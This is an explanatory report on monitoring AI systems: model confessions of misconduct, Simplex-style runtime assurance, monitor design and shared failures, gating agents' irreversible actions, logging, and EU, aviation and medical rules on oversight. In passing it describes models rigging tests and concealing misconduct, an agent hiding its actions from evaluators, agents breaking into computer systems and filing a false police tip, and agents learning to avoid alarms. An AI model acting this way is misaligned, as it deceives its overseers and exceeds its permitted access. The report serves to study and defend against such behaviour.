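A model's admission can be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits that they had not been trained to have, including inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of answers, and two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted misconduct gave a specific and sinister confession, which the question had largely shaped.

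A detailed admission gives an investigator something to verify. If a model reports that it wrote a program to recognize the test inputs, someone can look for that code. A report of good conduct provides no such lead, and confirming it may require examining the whole task. Developers can measure how often a model conceals misconduct only where they can independently establish what it did, and the rate they find may not apply to other kinds of misconduct. An operator should therefore treat an admission as a reason to investigate, but should not relax other checks because a model reports no misconduct.

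### Which anomalies a model can report

Self-reports work best for anomalies that the model can recognize and describe, such as instructions it broke, guesses it made, tests it rigged and secret goals it was given in a prompt. They work poorly when a sensor is faulty, a file is corrupted or the model mistakes an unfamiliar input for a familiar one. Detecting those problems requires input checks or an independent source of information. Detecting goals that a model can't put into words requires evidence from its behavior or activations.

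Even if a model can describe its misconduct, a single prompt could both cause the harmful action and suppress the report, as with refusal tokens. An outside monitor is less exposed to common-mode failure, in which one cause makes both the model and its monitor fail.

Timing also limits what a report can prevent. A system can hold back a written answer until it has checked the confession, but a confession that comes after an agent has deleted a database can only help the investigation. If the agent raises a flag when it issues the command, the system can prevent the deletion by checking for the flag before running the command.

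## How should the system around the model be designed for monitoring?

The system around the model needs a way to hold a flagged command and a safer action to take instead. A team can design both without retraining anything. Control engineers have worked on the same problem since the 1990s, for aircraft and factories whose main controllers are too complex to verify.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

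The Simplex architecture is a standard way to use a controller that nobody can prove safe. The complex controller runs the system because it performs best, while a simpler backup that engineers have verified stands by. A switch hands control to the backup when a safety condition is about to fail.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

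A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because its consequences lie in the future. The switch therefore predicts the state that the command would lead to. A state counts as safe if the backup controller could start from it and keep the system out of harm indefinitely. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a rule that amounts to this:

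command used = the complex controller's command, if it leads to a safe state; otherwise, the backup's command

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 10 meters per second, and the backup can brake at 5 meters per second squared. Stopping takes v²/(2a) = 10 meters, so the switch has to hand control to the backup by the time the car is 10 meters from the wall. If the car is still going at full speed 5 meters from the wall, a crash is already certain, so a monitor that checked only for collisions would act too late to prevent one.

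The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16, which dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The guarantee holds for any complex controller, but it depends on accurate predictions and on the rest of the system. Sha lists three things to verify: that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the backup or the switch, that the backup always runs in time, and that it works despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) said that keeping the parts separate can complicate a system's design, and that teams often overlook the processing time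 a monitor needs.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance. The backup proposes a complete escape plan, and the system accepts it only if it passes the check. If a new plan fails, the system can still follow the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the system provably prevented collisions.

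### Carrying the pattern over to learned components

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and they have extended it to neural networks. It is easiest to apply when the network only chooses commands. A network that interprets camera images creates a further problem, because the switch needs to know the true state of the world. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that if the vision model overlooks a pedestrian, every later check may be logically correct but based on a description of the scene that omits the pedestrian.

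*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a monitored system for a taxiing aircraft. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and steer. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means: one uses GPS, one uses a program that detects the painted line, and one uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. The system relies on the monitor estimate with the highest confidence and gives one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.

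Cofer's team tested the design by training a network only on morning images and then using it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but this was a demonstration and didn't measure a failure rate. The team also used a monitor that compares inputs with the training data, but only to help decide when the network could resume control after an intervention. A mistake by that monitor is less dangerous because the other three are still running.

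The pattern needs a monitor and a backup that are simpler than the learned component, and Cofer asks whether engineers can always define them. They can for taxiing, because the aircraft has to stay near a line and can stop. For a chatbot that answers medical questions, no short formula separates safe answers from harmful ones, and a refusal can also do harm.

A monitor can check only what the rest of the system exposes. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a vision component report its uncertainty and the conditions in which its answer holds, and that it return "unknown" where appropriate. If the component passes on only the word "pedestrian", a later monitor cannot recover this information.

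### Monitoring the present, the near past and the near future

Kaakai and Raffi observe that one wrong answer seldom causes an accident, because safety engineers design systems so that no single failure can cause one. An error that persists is more dangerous, since something else may fail while it lasts. They therefore propose monitoring over three timescales, aiming for a high detection rate "by design of the online monitor".

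Suppose a model's output should stay within 2 units of a known line. Present-time monitoring catches an error of 2.5. Near-past monitoring catches errors that swing between +1.5 and −1.5 over several cycles, which are within the limit but may be an early sign of failure. Near-future monitoring catches errors that rise from 0.2 to 0.8 to 1.4, because at that rate the error would reach 2.6 two cycles later.

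They also list five design principles, which large industrial companies drew up in the French research program Confiance.ai:

- The monitor should catch every anomaly while keeping false alarms to a minimum.
- Its sophistication should match how critical the AI function is.
- It should be "smart" enough to manage complexity and performance.
- It should share no failure mode with the AI function that could endanger safety.
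- It should not itself create an unacceptable risk to safety or security.

The first of these is a goal that no real monitor fully meets, and the third is too vague to guide a design. The last two are more useful because they rule out particular designs, such as a monitor that relies on the same faulty sensor as the model or one that can slam on the brakes because of a software fault.

Kaakai and Raffi tested part of the approach at a Renault plant that makes rear axles, where a classifier judges from photographs whether each weld is acceptable. Their monitor treats the classifier as a black box and checks only whether a photograph is too dark, too bright or too blurred. They set the limits by testing the classifier on altered photographs and finding where its performance dropped sharply. LNE, a French testing and certification body, then evaluated the monitor independently on 11,000 images.

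| Problem with the photograph | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Too dark | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Too bright | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The monitor caught nearly all the bad photographs, but between a fifth and a third of its alarms were false. Its precision would be lower in the factory if bad photographs were rarer there than in the test. Renault also can't tell from the recall figures how many of the classifier's wrong verdicts the monitor catches. If the classifier misjudges a weld in a sharp, well-lit photograph, nothing about the photograph should trigger an alarm.

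These results cover only present-time monitoring, because the other two parts were still in development. Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, which also opened Renault's weld inspection to outside teams as a competition, describes a human operator as still inspecting the welds. The test does show that a team can design a monitor into a system without changing the model. The team measured where the classifier is reliable and checked that each photograph fell within those limits.

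### When the model and its monitor fail together

The fourth principle conflicts with much of what makes built-in monitors attractive. A monitor that uses the model's own features has access to evidence that an outside monitor lacks, but it is more exposed to common-mode failure, because whatever corrupts those features can disable the model and the monitor together. Let e be the share of cases the model gets wrong, c the share of those errors whose cause also defeats the monitor, and m the share of the remaining errors that the monitor misses. Then:

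undetected errors = e × [c + (1 − c) × m]

Suppose the model errs on 1% of cases and the monitor independently misses 10% of those errors, so c is zero. Out of 10,000 cases, the model gets 100 wrong and the monitor misses 10 of them, or 0.1% of all cases. If half of the errors instead have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, the monitor misses all 50 of those and 5 of the other 50, so 55 errors go undetected, or 0.55% of all cases.

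In the second case, a better monitor of the same kind hardly helps. Cutting m from 10% to 1% would reduce the undetected errors only from 55 to about 50, while halving c, the share of common causes, would reduce them to about 33. Testing a monitor only on the kinds of error it was built to catch measures m but not c.

Running the same software on several computers and taking a vote doesn't protect against design errors, because every copy makes the same mistake (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). The same problem arises when a second copy of a language model monitors the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor to reduce shared failures.

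How independent a monitor is depends on the cause of the failure. In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, heavy image noise defeated the monitor that used the detector's activations, but not the one that measured the image directly. Both used the same camera image, but the second did not depend on how the network processed it. In fog, a second camera might fail along with the first, but a GPS receiver would not. Even Cofer's three monitors are not fully separate, because the line-detecting program can reset the GPS monitor's position and so pass on its own errors.

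Complete independence isn't always best, though, because an outside monitor may miss more. Suppose a feature-based monitor has a c of 20% and misses 5% of the other errors, while a monitor with its own sensor has a c of 2% but misses 20% of the rest. The first misses 24% of all errors, only slightly more than the second, which misses about 22%. If their misses are unrelated, only about 5% of errors escape both. But using both also adds up their false alarms, as happened with the runway monitors.

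### Designing an agent's actions

Designers can apply the same ideas to agents, even though an agent has no braking distance. In *GURU* (2026), a design for running engineering and other critical operations, learned agents do the complex work, a rules engine acts as the switch, and conventional, validated tools serve as the backup.

A rules engine has to be able to interpret the agent's actions, so it helps to limit the agent to a fixed set. If a customer-service agent can run any script, a monitor has to work out what each script would do. If the agent can only call a tool named "refund" with an order number and an amount, a few lines of code can check that the order exists and that the refund doesn't exceed the price. Sha restricts the fast sorting program in the same way, by letting it rearrange items but not change them.

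Fixed formats limit what an agent can do, and they protect the system only if the agent cannot achieve the same effect another way. A coding agent needs to write arbitrary programs, so its designers can let it work freely in an isolated environment and require a fixed action, such as "publish", to move anything out.

Pauses matter most before irreversible steps. In the car example, the backup can prevent a crash only if it brakes by the last safe moment. For an agent, the equivalent moment comes just before it sends an email or permanently deletes a file, because no later action can fully restore the earlier state. A system can let the agent edit a draft freely and check the draft only before the agent sends it.

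Checking fewer steps also reduces false alarms. In Gao's example of ten independent checks at 5% each, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless task was about 40%. If the system checks only before three irreversible steps, the chance falls to 14%. But several harmless-looking steps may add up to an attack, so the check before an irreversible step should also cover the steps that led to it. The system can also run a command on a copy of the data first to see its effects.

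Designers should plan the fallback, meaning what the system does after an alarm, as carefully as the alarm itself. Stopping is usually safe for a taxiing aircraft, but an agent stopped halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without adding it to the other. Designers can avoid this by grouping such steps so that all of them take effect or none do. Other fallbacks are to remove the agent's write access, return to a saved state, or pass the task to a person or a conventional program.

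A complete log records each command, its result, the monitor's score and the system's response, along with the versions of the model and the monitor. The surrounding software should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tried to hide what it had done, and a log it wrote itself would be no more reliable than its other reports.

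The log also has to include cases where no alarm went off. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend recording every data path where a failure could violate a requirement, so that engineers can later find failures the monitor missed, which a log of alarms alone would not contain. Complete logs take storage and may hold private data, but some laws require them.

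### Delay and alarms

A monitor's verdict has to leave enough time for the fallback to work. If detection takes t seconds, the car in the earlier example needs this much distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 10 meters per second, a half-second delay raises the car's stopping distance from 10 to 15 meters. At half that speed, the car needs only 5 meters, even with the delay. This is why Cofer's system has a "slow" command. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

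Waiting to confirm an alarm reduces false alarms but delays the response. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate in each cycle, and the system responds only after three alarms in a row. If the cycles are independent, the false-positive rate for any three cycles falls to about 0.01%, but the chance of catching an anomaly in its first three cycles falls to 73%. In practice the cycles are seldom independent. For example, a dirty lens can cause one false alarm after another. An agent can usually wait longer than a car, so its designers can use slower and more thorough checks.

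False alarms can make people disable a monitor. While the F-16's collision-avoidance system was being developed, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They had pilots dive toward the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with elevator doors, where a false alarm does little harm and an undetected person could be badly hurt.

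If people handle the alarms, the system needs a default for when nobody responds. For an irreversible action, the safer default is usually to keep it on hold. Reviewers also lose concentration when almost everything they see is normal. Kaakai and Raffi give this as Renault's reason for using AI to help its weld inspectors, and the same applies to people who review an agent's alarms.

Designers must also decide when the model gets control back. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger passes, it may flip back and forth between the model and the backup. Keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met prevents this but interrupts the work for longer. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to a neural controller and also retrains it after it has proposed an unsafe command. Retraining is reasonable when the system can measure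 danger directly, such as by the distance from an obstacle. Retraining an agent to avoid alarms is riskier, because the agent might learn to do the same thing without setting one off.

### After a model update

Simplex began as a way to make updates safe. Sha and colleagues describe a paradox in systems where several computers vote. Upgrading only a minority of the computers has no effect, but upgrading a majority makes the whole system fail if the new software has a bug. With Simplex, the new software can take control at once because the trusted controller is ready to replace it.

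Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the complex controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof never relied on the controller. Most monitors for AI models lack this advantage. The table shows what an update can invalidate.

| Basis of the monitor | What an update can invalidate |
|---|---|
| A physical safety condition with a verified backup | How often the backup takes over, but not the safety proof |
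| Limits on the input, such as brightness | The limits, if the team based them on the old model's errors |
| The model's activations | The whole monitor |
| The model's written reasoning or reports | The measured recall and false-positive rate |

The weld monitor belongs in the second row because its brightness limits are based on where the old classifier began to fail, even though it doesn't use the classifier's internals. A new classifier might work on darker photographs, which would make some alarms unnecessary, or fail on photographs within the current limits.

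Zheng and colleagues suggest writing down what each component assumes and what it guarantees to the others. If an updated component still meets the same terms, engineers need to recheck only that component. This works for a guarantee such as "position accurate to within one meter". Such a guarantee is much harder to write for a language model whose behavior may change in ways that nobody thought to specify.

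Before releasing a new model, a team can run it and its monitor on logged cases and artificial anomalies, then compare recall and false alarms with those of the old version. A company that rents a model should repeat these tests whenever the provider changes the model, and can run a fixed set of tests regularly in case the provider doesn't announce a change.

Thresholds can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, for example when a factory replaces its lamps. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest recalibrating monitors at set intervals as part of maintenance. Engineers should first check the recent data for missed anomalies, or the recalibrated monitor may treat them as normal.

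## Which laws, standards and commitments call for built-in monitoring?

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU to design them to keep logs and to let people detect anomalies. The Act does not set a minimum share of anomalies that must be caught.

The Act mostly defines "high-risk" by use. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the change came just before the original date of 2 August 2026.

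### What the AI Act requires of a design

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor it in use. The article lists specific items to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

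The logs must also help people identify a "substantial modification", a change after sale that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Retraining a model already on the market to make anomalies easier to detect could therefore require a new assessment. Providers could avoid this by settling the monitor's design before the first sale, or at least by including later retraining in the original plan.

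Article 14 concerns human oversight. Paragraph 3, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system before sale "when technically feasible", or to identify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these measures must enable the people in charge to monitor the system's operation, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies", and to override or stop the system. Those people must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

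"Built into the system" here covers more than changes to the model. Renault's weld monitor leaves the classifier unchanged, but it would probably count if a provider sold it as part of the system. Article 14 doesn't require an automatic alarm. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a trained person with a good display might be enough.

This flexibility makes the duty hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that auditors can check documentation or cybersecurity against fixed standards, but can't easily check whether oversight is effective that way. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier see a related weakness in the Act's rule on over-reliance, which mainly makes providers responsible for awareness of the problem, although they note that the system's design and the setting where people use it also cause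 it.

Adding a required detection rate would be complicated. Google's preferred probe, for example, would pass a rule requiring 90% recall if the test used known jailbreaks, but fail badly if the test used attacks rewritten as stories. A regulator would have to specify the test cases as well as the rate, and providers would then tune their monitors to those cases.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what. For example, a log might show that a reviewer approved a flagged action two seconds after the alarm, but not whether the reviewer knew the decision was theirs.

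### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. The Commission was originally going to prescribe a template for the plan. The Council of the EU describes the proposal to drop the template in favor of more flexibility. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amended article requires the Commission to publish guidance instead.

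Article 72's starting date is less clear than those of Articles 12 and 14. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Article 72 as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some Annex I products. If that is right, providers already have to monitor these products, two years before the law requires the products to keep logs.

Article 72 doesn't require an online monitor. A provider could comply by analyzing the logs monthly, which might reveal that a classifier has become less accurate but would be too late to stop individual errors.

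### Aviation and medical devices

Aviation guidance is more specific about what to monitor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Under this guidance, applicants define the operating domain, then design the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within that domain in both range and distribution. The system should also monitor its outputs and alert the crew or other users to deviations. Their training should cover how to respond.

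The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA moved toward formal rules in November 2025 by publishing proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. The AI Act's requirements apply to certified aircraft only indirectly, through aviation law. The Omnibus also amended the EU's main civil aviation regulation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Aviation engineers can also calculate how many errors a monitor may miss. They classify each failure by its consequences, and a "hazardous" failure on a large airplane should normally occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. If a vision model makes an error of this severity once in 10,000 hours and the monitor is the only protection, the monitor may miss at most one in 1,000 of these errors, including those missed because of common-mode failures. The combined runway monitors in Dario and colleagues' test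 missed about half of the detector's errors. Those were errors on single images, many of which would do no harm in flight, but the gap is large enough that an aircraft designer would want other safeguards as well.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts more weight on performance over time. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices warns that a model may get worse when patients, equipment or clinical practice change. It recommends that a manufacturer's monitoring plan describe how the company will detect declines in performance, find their causes, correct them and inform users. The FDA does not generally require such a plan when it clears a device based on its similarity to an existing one.

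This, too, is mostly trend monitoring. A hospital could learn that a scan-reading model misses more tumors than last year, yet the doctor would get no warning about the scan being read. Separate FDA guidance on planned changes is more useful for a built-in monitor. A manufacturer can get advance authorization for specified updates, such as retraining on new data, if it also specifies how it will test them. The test plan could include rechecking the monitor after each update.

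### What AI companies have promised

Articles 12 and 14 apply to a general-purpose language model only when someone uses it in a high-risk system. Whether the model's reasoning stays readable depends mostly on voluntary commitments.

OpenAI's commitments are fairly specific. Guan and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the company aims to avoid strong optimization pressure directly on its models' reasoning. It will also publish monitorability results for new frontier reasoning models for as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy, and it added results to the system cards of older models back to o3. OpenAI could back away from both commitments, since it only aims to avoid the pressure and decides for itself when monitorability has stopped being important. The company did report the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, but publishing the result didn't prevent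 it.

In its January 2026 brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommended that all developers publish monitorability evaluations and, "all else equal", prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice". The Forum doesn't recommend that companies show the raw reasoning to the public, because that would give them a reason to polish it. If the reasoning stays private, outsiders have to trust the company's figures or get special access.

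*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes such access for third parties, along with publishing four indicators. Naturalness and faithfulness describe the reasoning itself, while detection and uplift describe how effective monitoring is. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.

A model's architecture is harder to check from outside than its training. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can complete without writing readable text. A company could avoid revealing its design by publishing the figure as a multiple of an open model's depth. Outside evaluators could verify the figure by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false figures.

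The proposal would cover internal models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood includes prototypes because a company loses less by abandoning an architecture before it has invested heavily in it. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and let outside experts review their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months. Pachocki's comparison of OpenAI's current models with GPT-4 is the kind of figure that Redwood wants someone independent to confirm.

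### Advice in Britain and an argument for accountability

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary action. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wants to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards. It considers this work urgent partly because risks now appear during development, before a model reaches the public.

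The institute's *Technical primer* of 2 December 2026 applies this approach to monitorability and presents best practice as a way to deal with monitoring's weaknesses. It ties potential harm to an agent's access and the stakes of its work, so an agent working on critical infrastructure needs closer monitoring than one that drafts letters. It also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Before it began giving this advice, AISI interviewed 25 experts from companies, governments, universities and other organizations about how oversight could degrade and which technical measures might preserve it.

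Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter take a firmer position in *Suspicious Minds*, a 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare. They argue that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability", because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They begin with incidents from 2026. In one, OpenAI's internal agents spent multiple days trying to break into computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself. In another, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

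Such cases show why monitorability matters to the law as well as to safety. To work out who is responsible for a break-in, an investigator needs to know whether a user requested it, the agent misread an instruction, or the agent pursued a goal that its training had encouraged. The commands alone may fit all three explanations.

Investigators also need the records to be preserved. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. The AI Act, however, requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

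Better pretraining tends to reduce monitorability, so a law that applied O'Keefe and Winter's principle literally could block ordinary progress. A more workable version would let a developer release a less readable model if the developer showed through testing that monitors could still catch as much misconduct as before by using other evidence, such as the model's actions or activations.

### The case against requiring more

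Much of the cost of monitoring duties is the same for a small company as for a large one, so the Omnibus simplified documentation for small and medium-sized firms. For language models, there may also be a monitorability tax, meaning a slower or more expensive product.

A ban on hidden reasoning could also rule out more efficient architectures. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that such architectures might match today's performance at lower cost, and treat avoiding them as a coordination problem. Suppose hidden reasoning cut running costs by 30%. Each developer would gain by adopting it whatever its rivals did, even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept reasoning readable. If the saving were 2%, a voluntary agreement might be enough. With larger savings, keeping reasoning readable would probably require a law or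 an international agreement.

Delaney and colleagues recommend some steps that make sense whatever developers must give up to keep models' reasoning readable, such as publishing evaluations and preparing ways for governments to verify compliance. They also recommend research on how to monitor architectures without readable reasoning, in case efforts to preserve it fail.

The best argument against writing one monitoring technique into law is that it may become less effective. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A law that required developers to monitor this reasoning could keep them running a check that no longer caught much, and might discourage them from moving to a better one.

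Methods for measuring monitorability are also unsettled. In tests that add a hint to the prompt, Guan and colleagues sampled each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. They originally scored monitorability on every problem where the hint seemed to increase the behavior being tested. But if a hint has no effect and the behavior occurs 10% of the time either way, the hint will seem to increase it on about four problems in ten by chance. The monitor then loses points for failing to detect an influence that doesn't exist.

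In a test of deliberate underperformance, the original scoring method made monitorability appear to fall late in one model's training. In April 2026 the team corrected the method by using 60% of the samples to decide whether a hint had a clear effect and the rest to compute the score. From about training step 600, too few problems passed the hint check for the team to report any score. A law that had set a minimum score based on the original method could have penalized a developer for a decline that was only noise.

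A duty to publish results, keep logs and give independent testers access avoids much of this risk, because the tests can change without a new law. But it protects less, because a company can fully comply while its models become harder to monitor.
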